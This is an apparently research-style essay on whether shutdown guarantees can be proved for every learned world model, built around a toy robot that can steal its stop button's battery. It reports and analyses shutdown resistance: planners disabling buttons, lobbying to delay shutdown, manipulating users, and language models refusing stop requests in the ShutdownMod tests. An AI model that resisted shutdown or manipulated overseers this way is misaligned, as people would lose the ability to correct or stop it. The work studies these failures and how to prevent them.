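# Can a shutdown guarantee be proved for every world model an agent might learn?

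## What is being asked, and a small example

A shutdown guarantee is a proof that people can switch an AI agent off and that the agent will do nothing to prevent it. Many agents now choose their actions using a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. World models differ from agent to agent, and some keep changing while the agent works. Someone who wants a guarantee can examine each model separately or try to write one proof that covers every model of a certain kind. Whether such a proof is possible is a question for research on corrigibility. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Most of the tools for answering the question come from programming language theory and formal verification, the practice of proving that systems behave as specified.

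### World model, reward, planner

The agent has three main parts. Its world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, usually by giving a probability to each possible next state. Its reward function assigns a number to each step. Its planner runs candidate courses of action through the world model, adds up the reward each would bring on average, and picks the one with the highest total.

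*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a world model from a policy and a value function, which people confuse with it. A policy maps a situation directly to an action. A value function reduces the expected future to a single number or a distribution of numbers. A world model can be used to answer one what-if question after another, which makes it useful for planning. The robot planners tested in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) simulate many short action sequences, score each by how close it comes to a target, carry out the first actions of the best one, observe the result and plan again.

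The planner needs only a few operations from the world model, such as listing the possible next states after an action, and those operations must meet certain conditions, such as returning probabilities that add up to one. The operations and their conditions make up the interface. Wang and colleagues sort learned world models into five overlapping families, from predictors that work on a compressed internal state to video generators. They observe that the architectural labels change quickly while the interfaces that matter for safety stay fairly stable, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone hoping to prove things about the interface.

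### The robot and the battery

The robot that follows is an invention with round numbers. It acts for three steps and earns 10 for each step it spends working. After step 1 a person presses the stop button with probability 0.5, and a stopped robot earns nothing from then on. The button runs on a battery. In step 1 the robot can take this battery instead of working, which earns it 6 and leaves the button dead. If its world model has all of this right, the planner compares two totals:

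- Work first: 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20
- Take the battery: 6 + 20 = 26

The planner takes the battery because doing so loses 4 in work but avoids an expected loss of 10. Nobody programmed the robot to preserve itself, and the reward function contains no term for the button.

If the model gives a press probability p, the expected loss is 20p, so the planner takes the battery whenever p is above 0.2. Longer jobs make this worse by lowering the threshold. With n steps and still only one possible press, the threshold is 0.4 / (n − 1), which is about 0.044 for ten steps and about 0.004 for a hundred. A planner that looks only one step ahead compares 10 for working with 6 for taking the battery, so it works.

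Short horizons limit some real planners. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a model predicting five steps ahead ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, while their robot tasks took 16 to 53 steps. But relying on this limit for safety would be unwise. When the model predicted all the way to the target, the reliable range grew to at least twenty steps, and ten are more than enough to make the battery worthwhile.

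The robot example is a special case of an older result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once (worth U), switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot treats the person's decision as chance, with probability q of being allowed to proceed, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth qU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. The paper also shows that a robot can gain by letting the person decide if it is unsure what the person wants and treats a press of the switch as evidence of what they want.

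Researchers disagree about how much this example tells us about real agents. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the standard arguments for shutdown resistance need strong extra assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. He argues that a request to stop is informative, and that an agent that gives weight to human preferences would often have reason to comply. This objection doesn't apply to the battery robot, but only because the example defines its reward to count only work and its model to treat the press as a coin toss. The example therefore shows what follows from those assumptions, but not how often they hold.

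But relying on the agent to learn the right lesson from the button press can fail if its reward function contains an error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave such an agent a reward function with a sign error in 10% of cases. The faulty version ignored the stop instruction, and the losses were large enough that no human strategy had a positive expected payoff. Because a stop button is meant for when something else has gone wrong, Carey would rather the guarantee depended on one small verified module than on all of the agent's beliefs and values being correct.

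Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded coding and terminal sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven language models, which had a tool for checking that the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the setting. The highest overall failure rate in any setting was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the terminal tasks. The same model failed in 18.2% of tests that used a plain instruction to stop in recorded developer conversations. No model complied fully in every scenario. Some carried on after verifying the request, citing unfinished work, which at least resembles the robot's arithmetic. In many of the other refusals, the models expressed doubts about the request or gave no reason, and a stated reason does not establish the cause. These models have no separate planner to inspect, but they may still fall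 under the question, because *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent good enough at long, varied goals must have learned a world model implicitly.

### One planner, every model

Write M for the world model, I for the interface and P for the shutdown property. A generic guarantee has this form:

**For every M: if M meets I, then the agent running M has P.**

There are several candidates for P, and they are not equivalent; for the robot, let P be "does not take the button's battery".

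The claim is that one planner works for every M. Reversing the quantifiers, so that every M has some planner that works, gives a much weaker claim, because engineers could then look at each model first and build a planner to suit it. In the robot example, the ordinary reward-maximising planner is fine with a model that puts p at 0.1, since working first is worth 28 and the battery 26. With a model that puts p at 0.5, the engineers would need a different planner. Each model has a planner that suits it, but the ordinary planner still fails the generic test, which requires one planner to work for every model.

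The guarantee would hold for the ordinary planner with every qualifying M if we added to the interface I the condition that the model must predict a press with probability below 0.2. The proof takes one line but is nearly worthless, because if the person presses half the time, every accurate model fails the condition. The proof is also easy for a planner that shuts the robot down immediately, since that planner has property P under any model. A generic guarantee is worth having only if useful models can meet the interface and the agent still gets its work done.

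The guarantee can be stated for one reward function, fixed in advance, or for every reward function. Carey's example of a sign error is a reason to state it for every reward function.

The usual alternative is to verify one known model with one known planner. This is easier, and it may be enough for a frozen system in a controlled setting. But if the model keeps learning, its parameters change, and a proof about the old parameters does not cover the new ones. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes updating a world model with a gradient step (a small correction to its parameters) after an observed transition, then immediately planning with the updated model. Its conclusion recommends continuing to train the model in deployment rather than freezing it.

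Suppose the robot learned its model from a person who pressed stop one time in ten. An inspector correctly verifies that the planner will leave the battery alone. Then the robot goes to work for someone who presses stop half the time. Its estimate of p rises past 0.2, and the planner takes the battery. The guarantee fails without any malfunction, because the model became more accurate.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training first and verifying afterwards unsatisfactory and brittle when environments and goals change, and proposes verifying continually as the agent learns. A generic guarantee, by contrast, would still hold after a learning update as long as the updated model met the interface. Someone would have to check that it did, so the approach is useful only if checking the interface is easier than redoing the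 proof.

Proofs of roughly this kind exist. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) starts with a warehouse robot certified to get safely from one room to the next with probability at least 0.88. An obstacle then appears in another room. Without retraining anything, the paper derives a new figure of 0.70 that holds for every possible change in the robot's dynamics, provided the dynamics outside the affected room stay the same. In the experiments, the method needed about a thousandth of the computation of a full re-certification. This guarantee covers changes in how the world behaves while the robot's policy stays fixed. For a planning agent, a new model also means new behaviour, so the proof must cover whatever the planner does with the new predictions.

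### True in the model and true in the world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses two diagrams for every agent. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts. The other shows the planning world, which the agent's computer builds from its learned predictions and where the planner looks for the best course of action to take in the learning world. Holtman calls learning "reasonable" when the predictions approximate the real environment well enough for the application. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) also puts the world model inside the agent, separate from the true environment, and identifies the gap between the two as what limits learned world models.

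If the battery is instead worth 12, and the robot's model treats it as a spare part with no connection to the button, taking it is worth 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 22, against 20 for working, so the planner takes it. The button still works in every future the model predicts, and a proof of this would contain no mistake, but taking the battery disables the real button. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a planner can report no violations and still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event. A guarantee about the world therefore needs a further premise connecting "button works" in the model to the actual button. Researchers call this connection grounding, and reasoning about the planner cannot establish it.

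Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same limit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, their own programme, in which a verifier proves an AI system safe relative to a world model. The verifier uses this model whether or not the agent plans with one. They grade approaches from Level 0, which has no world model, through Level 1, which uses trained black-box simulators, up to Level 5, where the safety specification covers all possible worlds and no model is necessary. A generic guarantee covers every model an agent might have. That "every" can make it look like Level 5, but the guarantee does not yet establish anything about the world outside the agent.

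They also give a simple way to estimate the gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved in the model over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 97% for the three-step robot, but for a thousand steps it is less than one in ten thousand, too low to give any assurance. Even the 97% may be too high, because the error rate has to hold for the steps the planner actually chooses, and, as Wang and colleagues note, planners tend to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

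### Ways to attempt the proof

The literature contains at least five approaches to proving a guarantee of this kind, though few of the works were written to prove exactly this.

- **Proof from the planner's type:** if the planner's code must work for a type of state it knows nothing about, it has to treat all representations of that type alike, and this principle, parametricity, limits what the planner can do with any model.
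- **Removing the stop button from the plans:** Holtman's agent plans in an imagined world where pressing the button has no effect on it, so the planner has no direct reason to interfere.
- **Ranking shutdown above the task:** the agent compares plans on shutdown first and on the task only to break ties, a response to results such as the proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that no single reward total can meet five standard corrigibility criteria across a whole class of environments.
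- **Proof for a set of models:** the verifier accepts a plan only if it is safe under every model in a set that is meant to contain the real world's behaviour.
- **A separate verified part:** a small module outside the planner carries out the stop, in the spirit of Carey's proposal, and the proof then has to rule out that the planner disables the module or finds a way round it.

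## Choosing the shutdown property to prove

For the battery robot, the shutdown property P was "does not take the button's battery". That rules out one way to avoid shutdown, but the robot might have others, such as blocking the corridor to the button, and nobody can list them all in advance. A guarantee worth proving needs a more general property, and the property we choose determines how much we have to assume to prove it.

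### Five desiderata, four properties

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up a list of requirements that much later work has reused. In their model the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It maximises a utility function U, which the programmers assemble from a normal part (for the task) and a shutdown part. They ask five things of U:

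1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or cause a press in some other way.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the normal part.

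The first item, response, requires the agent to stop when the stop signal reaches it. The two items about preventing and causing presses require indifference, meaning that the planner's expected value does not depend on whether someone presses the button. The item about subagents requires inheritance, meaning that people can also shut down the agents that this agent builds or modifies. The last item excludes useless solutions, such as a robot that switches itself off at once.

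Preservation, the property that the agent's actions leave the button working in the real world, is not listed as a separate item. It comes from a looser description, earlier in the same paper, of a corrigible agent as one that tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about them.

Soares and colleagues do not sort the properties this way, but the sorting is useful here because the four properties are about different things, though none is about what the human wants. Response concerns only the agent's input and output. Indifference concerns a number that the planner computes from the world model, so proving it requires assuming something about the model but nothing about the real button. Preservation concerns the real button, so proving it requires grounding. Inheritance concerns other agents, possibly running different code, so proving it requires some way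 to recognise them and some knowledge of how they behave.

Some later lists are shorter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three requirements: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown mechanism, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. An agent could meet all three and still build a second agent that nobody can stop.

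### Response takes one line of code

Response is easy to prove for every world model. The agent's main function needs one extra line at the top:

```
if stop_signal: return NULL_ACTION
return planner(world_model, reward, state)
```

When the signal is on, the function returns before the planner runs, so the model cannot affect the output. The proof also works for every reward function, including Carey's faulty ones. The model matters only because of how long its operations take. The agent checks the signal once per step, so if an operation never finishes, the agent never checks again. The interface therefore needs a time limit on each operation, or something outside the planner has to interrupt it.

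Soares and colleagues agree that programming simple agents to stop is straightforward. They think the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, obstructing the button, manipulating the programmers or building new agents without buttons. The battery robot is already such an agent. The extra line does not change its two totals, because the model had already predicted that a press would stop the robot. The theorem about the extra line remains true even though the planner still takes the battery and the signal never comes on.

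*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates a similar case. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol car production, after which it loses 2 for each one. Electric cars always earn 1. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can delay them by lobbying, which reduces that step's output from ten cars to nine. When people pressed the button, the agent switched to electric cars. But it lobbied for delay in every simulation where lobbying had any effect. When each step of lobbying delayed the press by more than one step, people never pressed the button within the factory's 25-step lifetime.

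The second gap is between the null action and shutting down, since the line of code doesn't specify how the agent should stop partway through a task. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

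### Indifference is a balance, and it leaves gaps

An obvious fix is to reward the robot for being stopped. If a stopped robot receives c, working first is worth 20 + 0.5c, while taking the battery is still worth 26, so the robot leaves the battery alone once c is above 12. Suppose the robot can also provoke a press, with an action that earns 6 instead of 10 and makes the press certain. That action is worth 6 + c, so the robot provokes the press once c is above 28. When c is between 12 and 28, the robot works first and does neither. If taking the battery and provoking the press gave up less reward, both limits would move toward 20, the value of the two remaining steps of work.

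Soares and colleagues prove that, in their model, too low a payoff for shutdown makes it worthwhile for the agent to give up some payoff elsewhere to prevent a button press, and too high a payoff makes it worthwhile to do so to cause one. Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press in the car factory. The agent lobbied for a later press when the value was below 2, lobbied for an earlier press when it was above 2, and did not lobby when it was exactly 2.

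A payment of 20 suits every press probability, but it does not suit every model, because the 20 is itself a prediction. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. With more to gain from carrying on, it now has a reason to prevent the press. So the payment has to follow the model's predictions. They analyse a correction term, based on an idea of Armstrong's, that makes the expected value of each action the same with and without a press. (Another route is to prove indifference from the structure of a causal diagram.)

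Even exact equality allows surprising behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Under the correction, the agent values an action at what it expects to earn if the button is not pressed. Once the arm is built, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. The agent is indifferent in the defined sense but still arranges for its own button to be pressed. Proving indifference therefore establishes less than the two desiderata that indifference was meant to capture.

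It also doesn't ensure preservation. If the battery robot receives 20 for being stopped and the battery is worth 12, then working first is worth 30 and taking the battery is worth 32. The robot takes the battery because the battery itself is valuable, and its model correctly predicts that this will leave the button dead. It doesn't ensure inheritance either. Soares and colleagues prove that their corrected agent would accept machinery that ignores shutdown commands in exchange for any gain in its task, however small.

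Preservation therefore needs its own statement, and it is easy to write one that holds trivially. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* counts the off-switch as functional in a state if waiting and then receiving an "off" command leads to a shutdown state. But it defines the shutdown states to include every state that results from waiting and then receiving an "off" command. Read literally, this makes the switch functional everywhere, including in a state where the battery is gone and the robot carries on working. Defining shutdown without mentioning the switch, for instance as the motors having no power, fixes this. The paper also scores preservation by the agent's belief that the switch works, which makes preservation a property of the agent's model. A robot would therefore pass if its model represented the battery as a spare part.

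### Obedience, vigilance and caution

None of this yet guarantees that the person comes out ahead. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, chose their properties so that they would imply exactly that. Their shutdown problem is a causal chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent makes a first decision D₁, which may influence the human's request H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. It then makes a second decision D₂, which may influence the outcome S, where S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is the human's utility. D₂ and S are separate to allow for an agent that tries to shut down but fails because it created subagents at D₁ that keep running.

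Write U₀ for the utility the human would get if the agent shut down, and i for the information the human has when deciding. With all expectations taken under the agent's actual behaviour, the three conditions are:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- Vigilance: if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0

The "do" in the first formula means we set the request to "shut down" from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have asked. Vigilance means the human asks for shutdown whenever, given their information, shutdown is better than letting the agent continue, though they may also ask at other times. Caution means shutting down leaves the human, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of zero. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never switch it off.

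Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, keeps the human vigilant with probability one and is cautious. They prove that any such agent is beneficial, meaning E[U] ≥ 0. The proof divides the human's possible information into two groups. In group A, shutdown is better than continuing. Vigilance means that the human asks for it, obedience means that it happens, and so E[U | i] = E[U₀ | i]. Outside A, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so E[U | i] ≥ E[U₀ | i]. Averaging over both groups gives

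E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

Their running example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value the conversation or be harmed by it. A running chatbot is worth +1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user it harms, and a stopped one is worth 0 to both. The chatbot can also manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want. If it leaves them alone and obeys, the average is ½. If it manipulates them and then obeys perfectly, it stops for the users who value it and keeps running for those it harms. Their equations then give an average of −½, so obedience without vigilance can be harmful.

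A chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask also averages ½, which is a reason to prove more than good outcomes. It scores −1 if the user's values change so that they simply want it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

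### Which of the three can be generic

Obedience is the most promising property to prove, because its formula contains no human values. But it requires that the request reach the agent, that the agent respond, and that the response end in a real shutdown that includes every subagent. The line of code guarantees the second step, response, for every model. The first step needs preservation, and the third needs inheritance and a definition of "shut down".

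Obedience also depends on which event H represents. If H is the person pressing the button, the battery robot is disobedient, because it can carry on after the button is pressed. If H is the signal arriving at the robot's input, the same robot is obedient. Anyone reading a proof of obedience should check which event it uses and whether its definition includes the "do". Carey and Everitt define a weaker version without the "do", in which the agent must never ignore a request that actually occurs. An agent can satisfy that version by preventing anyone from making a request.

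Vigilance cannot be generic, because it depends on the user as well as the agent. Suppose two users never ask for shutdown, and the agent helps one and harms the other. Only the first is vigilant, yet the world model, planner and interface can be identical in both cases. So the interface alone cannot determine whether vigilance holds, at least for an agent that does anything a user might object to. This follows from Carey and Everitt's definitions, though they do not put it this way. They describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and a particular human.

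Indifference alone is not enough either. Carey and Everitt prove that an indifferent agent is shutdown instructable in the weaker sense, but only by assuming, among other things, that indifference keeps the operator vigilant. In their counterexample, the agent gets a small reward for manipulating the operator. It has no incentive to change the shutdown request, but it manipulates the operator for the reward, and the operator then fails to request shutdown when they should.

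Caution fails as a generic property for a similar reason, because whether a sudden stop is harmful depends on who was relying on the agent and for what. An agent that runs an electricity network can have the same planner and interface as one that sorts photographs. Some partial substitutes, such as penalties for large or irreversible effects, do not require the human's exact values, but none of them proves that an agent is cautious.

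One could put the human's utility function into the interface. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions, and it is sound whenever some policy meets them. But they point out that if engineers had the human's true utility function, they could build an agent to maximise it, and that the stop button is there in case they got that function wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes the more practical course of deriving obedience from the agent's design and assuming vigilance and caution. It also proves that without such assumptions an agent can meet the shutdown criteria and still leave the human worse off on average.

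This suggests trying to prove response, indifference and parts of preservation and inheritance generically, and relying on training, monitoring and honest reporting by the agent to help people ask for shutdown at the right moments.

### Should the requirement hold everywhere?

Thorstad proposes a weaker requirement. The agent must shut down on request in circumstances C, must not try to prevent requests in circumstances C, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. A request need not involve a button. Thorstad leaves C open because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. For his argument about existential risk, C is the set of situations in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

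This restriction makes a generic proof harder, even though it weakens the requirement. Whether an action would lead to catastrophe is a fact about the world. If the agent uses its world model to decide whether it is in C, and the model fails to predict the danger, the agent will not apply the requirement. It is safer to prove the unrestricted version wherever that is easy, since it implies the restricted one for every C. For response, this takes one line of code. Restricting the requirement makes more sense where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the electricity network.

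Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This makes a generic proof easier, because the planner no longer has to value a press and no press exactly equally. It only has to value a press at least as much. If no model can predict a reward of more than 10 per step, and at most two steps remain, then giving a stopped robot a reward of 20 achieves this for every model, and nobody has to recalculate that reward when the model changes.

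The drawback is that the robot may want to be stopped. If its model predicts that the remaining work will earn only 5, the robot has a reason to provoke a press. Soares and colleagues call this potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building agents that want to shut down. It argues that this problem is less serious than it looks, because an agent with access to its own button will press it, and one that works out how to escape human control will shut down rather than hurt anyone.

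That answer works best for an agent that can reach the button. But such an agent may press it before doing any useful work, and keeping the button out of reach brings back the case that worried Soares and colleagues. It seems better to keep the ban on causing presses through harm or deception, but let the agent truthfully warn people that they should stop it. However, the property then refers to what people believe, which a proof about the planner alone cannot cover.

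| Property | What a generic proof must assume | What the proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The agent checks the signal at every step, and the model's operations finish in time | The agent outputs the null action whenever the signal reaches it |
| Indifference | The model distinguishes futures with and without a press, and the payment follows its predictions | The planner's expected value is the same with and without a press; it may still break the button for other reasons |
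| No gain from preventing a press | Rewards and the number of steps have known limits | By the planner's own estimate, a press is never worse than no press; it may try to cause one |
| Preservation | Grounding, and a definition of a working button that does not depend on the agent's beliefs | The real button still works after the agent has acted |
| Inheritance | A way to recognise the agents it builds or modifies, and knowledge of how they behave | People can shut those agents down too |
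| Obedience | Everything needed for response, preservation and inheritance, plus a definition of shutdown | Any request to shut down ends in a real shutdown |
| Vigilance | The human's values, information and behaviour | The human asks for shutdown whenever it is better than continuing |
| Caution | The human's values and the real effects of stopping | Shutting down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level, on average |
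| Thorstad's requirement | A reliable test for circumstances C | In C, the agent stops on request and does not try to prevent requests |

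## Writing the interface the world model must meet

Proofs of indifference and preservation both depend on what the world model can represent, and the interface states those requirements as checkable conditions. Stronger conditions make the shutdown proof easier, but fewer models meet them, and checking whether a particular model does is harder.

Any proposed condition should be one that a perfectly accurate model can meet. The earlier rule that the press probability must stay below 0.2 fails this test.

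### Types, a predicate and laws

A small interface for the battery robot has two operations:

```
next(state, action)  ->  probabilities of the possible next states
stop_pressed(state)  ->  true or false
```

The planner calls `next` to look ahead and `stop_pressed` to check whether the button is down in a given state. The table lists conditions on these operations from weak to strong, each added to the ones above it. A black-box model is one whose operations we can call but whose workings we cannot read. We devised this ordering for this question, and it is not a published standard, though the two accuracy conditions adapt criteria from Holtman.

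| Condition | What it rules out | Can we test it on a black-box model? |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Malformed answers, such as probabilities that add up to 1.3 | Yes, with a type checker and a check on each call |
| Readable predicate | Models that give the planner no way to ask about the button | We can test that the function exists, but not what it means |
| Laws | A predicate that contradicts itself, such as a latched button that releases on its own | Tests can find a violation but cannot show that there are none |
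| Accuracy on sensor readings | Models whose predictions differ from the readings in recorded situations | Yes, statistically, for situations like the recorded ones |
| Accuracy about actions | Models that are wrong about what an untried action does to the button | Only by trying the action, in reality or in a simulator we trust |

An interface that specifies only types permits a model that returns the current state whatever the robot does. The proof that the robot responds to a shutdown press still holds with such a model, because it requires only that the model return an answer in time. But indifference to a press cannot be guaranteed, because the planner has no way to identify which futures contain one.

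Holtman represents the button by a function, `stop_pressed(s)`, which returns true if the button is down in state s. But a function that always returns false also has the right type. A battery robot with that function expects no press, so it values working first at 30 and taking the battery at 26, and it leaves the battery alone. Any proof that the robot is indifferent to a press then holds only because the function never returns true.

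We can exclude that function by requiring the model to satisfy laws. If the real button latches, one law can require that once `stop_pressed` is true, it stays true in every possible next state. Another can require that it is true in some reachable states and false in others. Both laws are only about the model, so we can test them without the real robot by generating states and looking for a violation. Proving that the laws hold requires more, such as readable code or few enough states to check them all.

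Taking the battery changes whether a later press will register. Adding a law that no action can change this would let us prove preservation within the model in one line, but every accurate model would then fail the sanity check.

Laws also cannot determine what the predicate is about. For example, "it is past noon" obeys both laws over one working day, because it starts false, becomes true and stays true, but it has nothing to do with the button.

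### Comparing the model with the world

Tying the predicate to the real button requires comparing predictions with reality. Holtman's learning function 𝓛 takes the record o of everything observed so far and returns a prediction function L = 𝓛(o). The record is a list of (new state, old state, action) entries. L estimates the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and S gives the true probabilities. A perfect learner reaches L = S after some time and stays there, which Holtman considers generally impossible in complex real environments. A reasonable learner only has to reach L ≈ S, and the designer can define ≈ as, for instance, a minimum score on a benchmark.

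If one benchmark question in a thousand concerns the shutdown button, a world model can get all of those questions wrong and still score 99.9%, so the measure of closeness has to test the button separately.

L ≈ S also assumes that the model and the world have the same kind of state. A robot that sees through a camera has a model whose states may be lists of a few hundred numbers, and no one can compare such a list directly with a room. Holtman therefore compares sensor readings. The function sr(s) extracts a vector of readings from a real state, and the designer of the learning system must supply a matching function, srp(s), for the model's states. The criterion is that for every state s and every action a,

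P( sr(S₀ in the world) ≈ srp(S₀ in the model) ) = 1

P( sr(S₁ in the world) ≈ srp(S₁ in the model) ) = 1

Here S₀ is the present state and S₁ is the state after the action. The S₀ line tests the agent's estimate of the present state, and the S₁ line tests its prediction of the next state.

Apart from srp, the model's states may be impossible to interpret, and Holtman calls such models almost black boxes. This suits a generic guarantee because a planner that uses only `next` and srp works with any internal format. `stop_pressed` becomes one entry in the vector of readings.

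The criterion needs two changes, neither of them Holtman's, before a shutdown proof can use it. First, the interface must require sr to include the stop signal. The criterion lets sr include only the readings that the reward function uses, and the battery robot's reward counts only work, so sr could omit the signal and the criterion would then not cover the button. Second, the criterion must compare the probabilities of a press in the world and in the model, instead of two outcomes. If a person presses half the time, a random draw from the world and a separate draw from a perfect model agree only half the time, so even the perfect model fails a literal reading of the S₁ line.

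A model can also represent the present correctly and still predict badly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested this on a simulated pole balanced on a cart, leaving the description of the current state exact and adding noise to the predicted transitions. Decoders trained to read the physical state from the model's internal state still scored perfectly, but predictions and task reward got worse. So checking `stop_pressed` against the real button's current state does not show that it will be correct in the imagined states where the planner uses it.

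They call a model faithful if its encoding loses nothing about the state and if, for every state and action, predicting in the model gives the same result as acting in the world and then encoding the outcome. None of the three well-known model families they trained was faithful, even in very simple environments, though some still earned high rewards. A shutdown interface can require less, because it only has to preserve what affects the button, which for the battery robot includes the battery.

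### A perfect score on past data

The most important part of Holtman's criterion is that it must hold "for every state s and every action a". Holtman shows that if we compare the model with the world only on entries in the record, a model can score very well without ever using its action argument.

One such model is a giant lookup table that stores, for each state in the record, the state that came next. Another contains a simulation of the agent's own computer. When the planner queries this model about an action, it predicts the result of whatever the simulated computer outputs instead of the result of that action. Its predictions are correct on past data because the simulated output matches what the robot did.

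Suppose the battery robot worked in step 1 on each of 1,000 days, and a person pressed the button after that step on 500 of them. From this record, an accurate model and a lookup table both give a 0.5 probability of a stop signal after working. For taking the battery, the accurate model gives 0 because the button would have no power, but the lookup table still gives 0.5.

When the battery is worth 6, the planner using the lookup table values working at 20 and taking the battery at 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16, so it leaves the battery in place. When the battery is worth 12, taking it is worth 22, so the planner takes it, as did the robot whose model treated the battery as a spare part. A more careful planner, which rejects any action that the model predicts will disable the button, makes the same choices because the model doesn't predict that taking the battery will disable the button.

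More data of the same kind would not help. If a model fits the record, changing only its prediction for a state and action that the record lacks produces a second model that fits equally well. At most one of the two is right about that pair, but no test that uses only the record can accept one and reject the other. As *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out for learned models generally, predictors that agree wherever there is training data may disagree on new combinations of familiar states and actions.

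Holtman's remedy is a form of Occam's razor in which the learning system prefers the most compact of the models that fit the record equally well. Unlike a rule about what actions do, a lookup table gets longer as the record grows. Holtman expects this preference usually to produce a model that handles actions correctly when the record is large, especially if it includes some random exploration.

Without exploration, though, compactness can favour the wrong model. Nam and colleagues explain why. If π(a | s) is the probability that whoever produced the data chose action a in state s, the data show

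T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

where T is the true effect of each action. A robot that always works has π(work | start) = 1, so a model that leaves the action out loses no accuracy on the record and may well be shorter.

This happens to trained models, at least in part. In one of Nam and colleagues' tasks, an agent pushes a block to a target, and in the training data an agent far from the block nearly always moves toward it. When they swapped the recorded action for others, the model's prediction changed less in regions where the training behaviour was most predictable. The model then failed at a task that required only steering around the block. Radha and Goktas (2026) report a stronger effect in *UWM-JEPA*. After training on observed futures, the part of their model that responds to actions had shrunk to about 3% of the size of the part that ignores them. When they trained on simulated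 results of other actions, the two parts were about equal, but this required access to the simulator's internal state.

Swapping actions is an easy test for the battery robot as well. We compare the model's probability of a stop signal after working with its probability after taking the battery. If the two are the same, something is wrong. If they differ, that proves little. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) warns that a model can react to actions without reacting in the physically correct way.

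Even a record that contains the dangerous action can mislead a model. Suppose technicians have often removed the battery, but only when they had a fresh one ready. In the data, the button always works afterwards, so a model may learn that removing the battery is harmless. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), predicting from a logged action is the same as predicting the result of choosing that action only if the logged action carries no extra information about the world. Here, the logged removal also indicates that a technician with a spare is present.

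The direct solution is to let the robot try things. If 300 supervised trials of one action all match the model, we can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate for that action, in those conditions, is below 1%. But the trials we most need are the ones that disable the button, so they require another way to stop the robot. Holtman lists random exploration that damages a safety mechanism as a failure in its own right, and would switch off fully random exploration whenever something has entered a protected zone around the agent's computer. This is sensible, but it removes data about the situations where the model's accuracy matters most. Trials in a simulator avoid the danger, but they are useful only if the simulator's author knew what the battery was for.

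Preservation therefore needs action accuracy, which is the hardest condition to certify. Holtman accepts that no available technique provably eliminates the remaining risk of such learning failures.

### Which part of the model is the button?

Corrigibility proofs assume that the agent has a known ontology, meaning the set of states and objects in which its model describes the world, and that we can identify "button pressed" within it. Critics object that nobody knows how to do this reliably for a learned model, even an accurate one. They ask how an agent, even with a dedicated input that reads 0 or 1, would distinguish worlds in which a person presses the button from worlds in which a rock falls on it.

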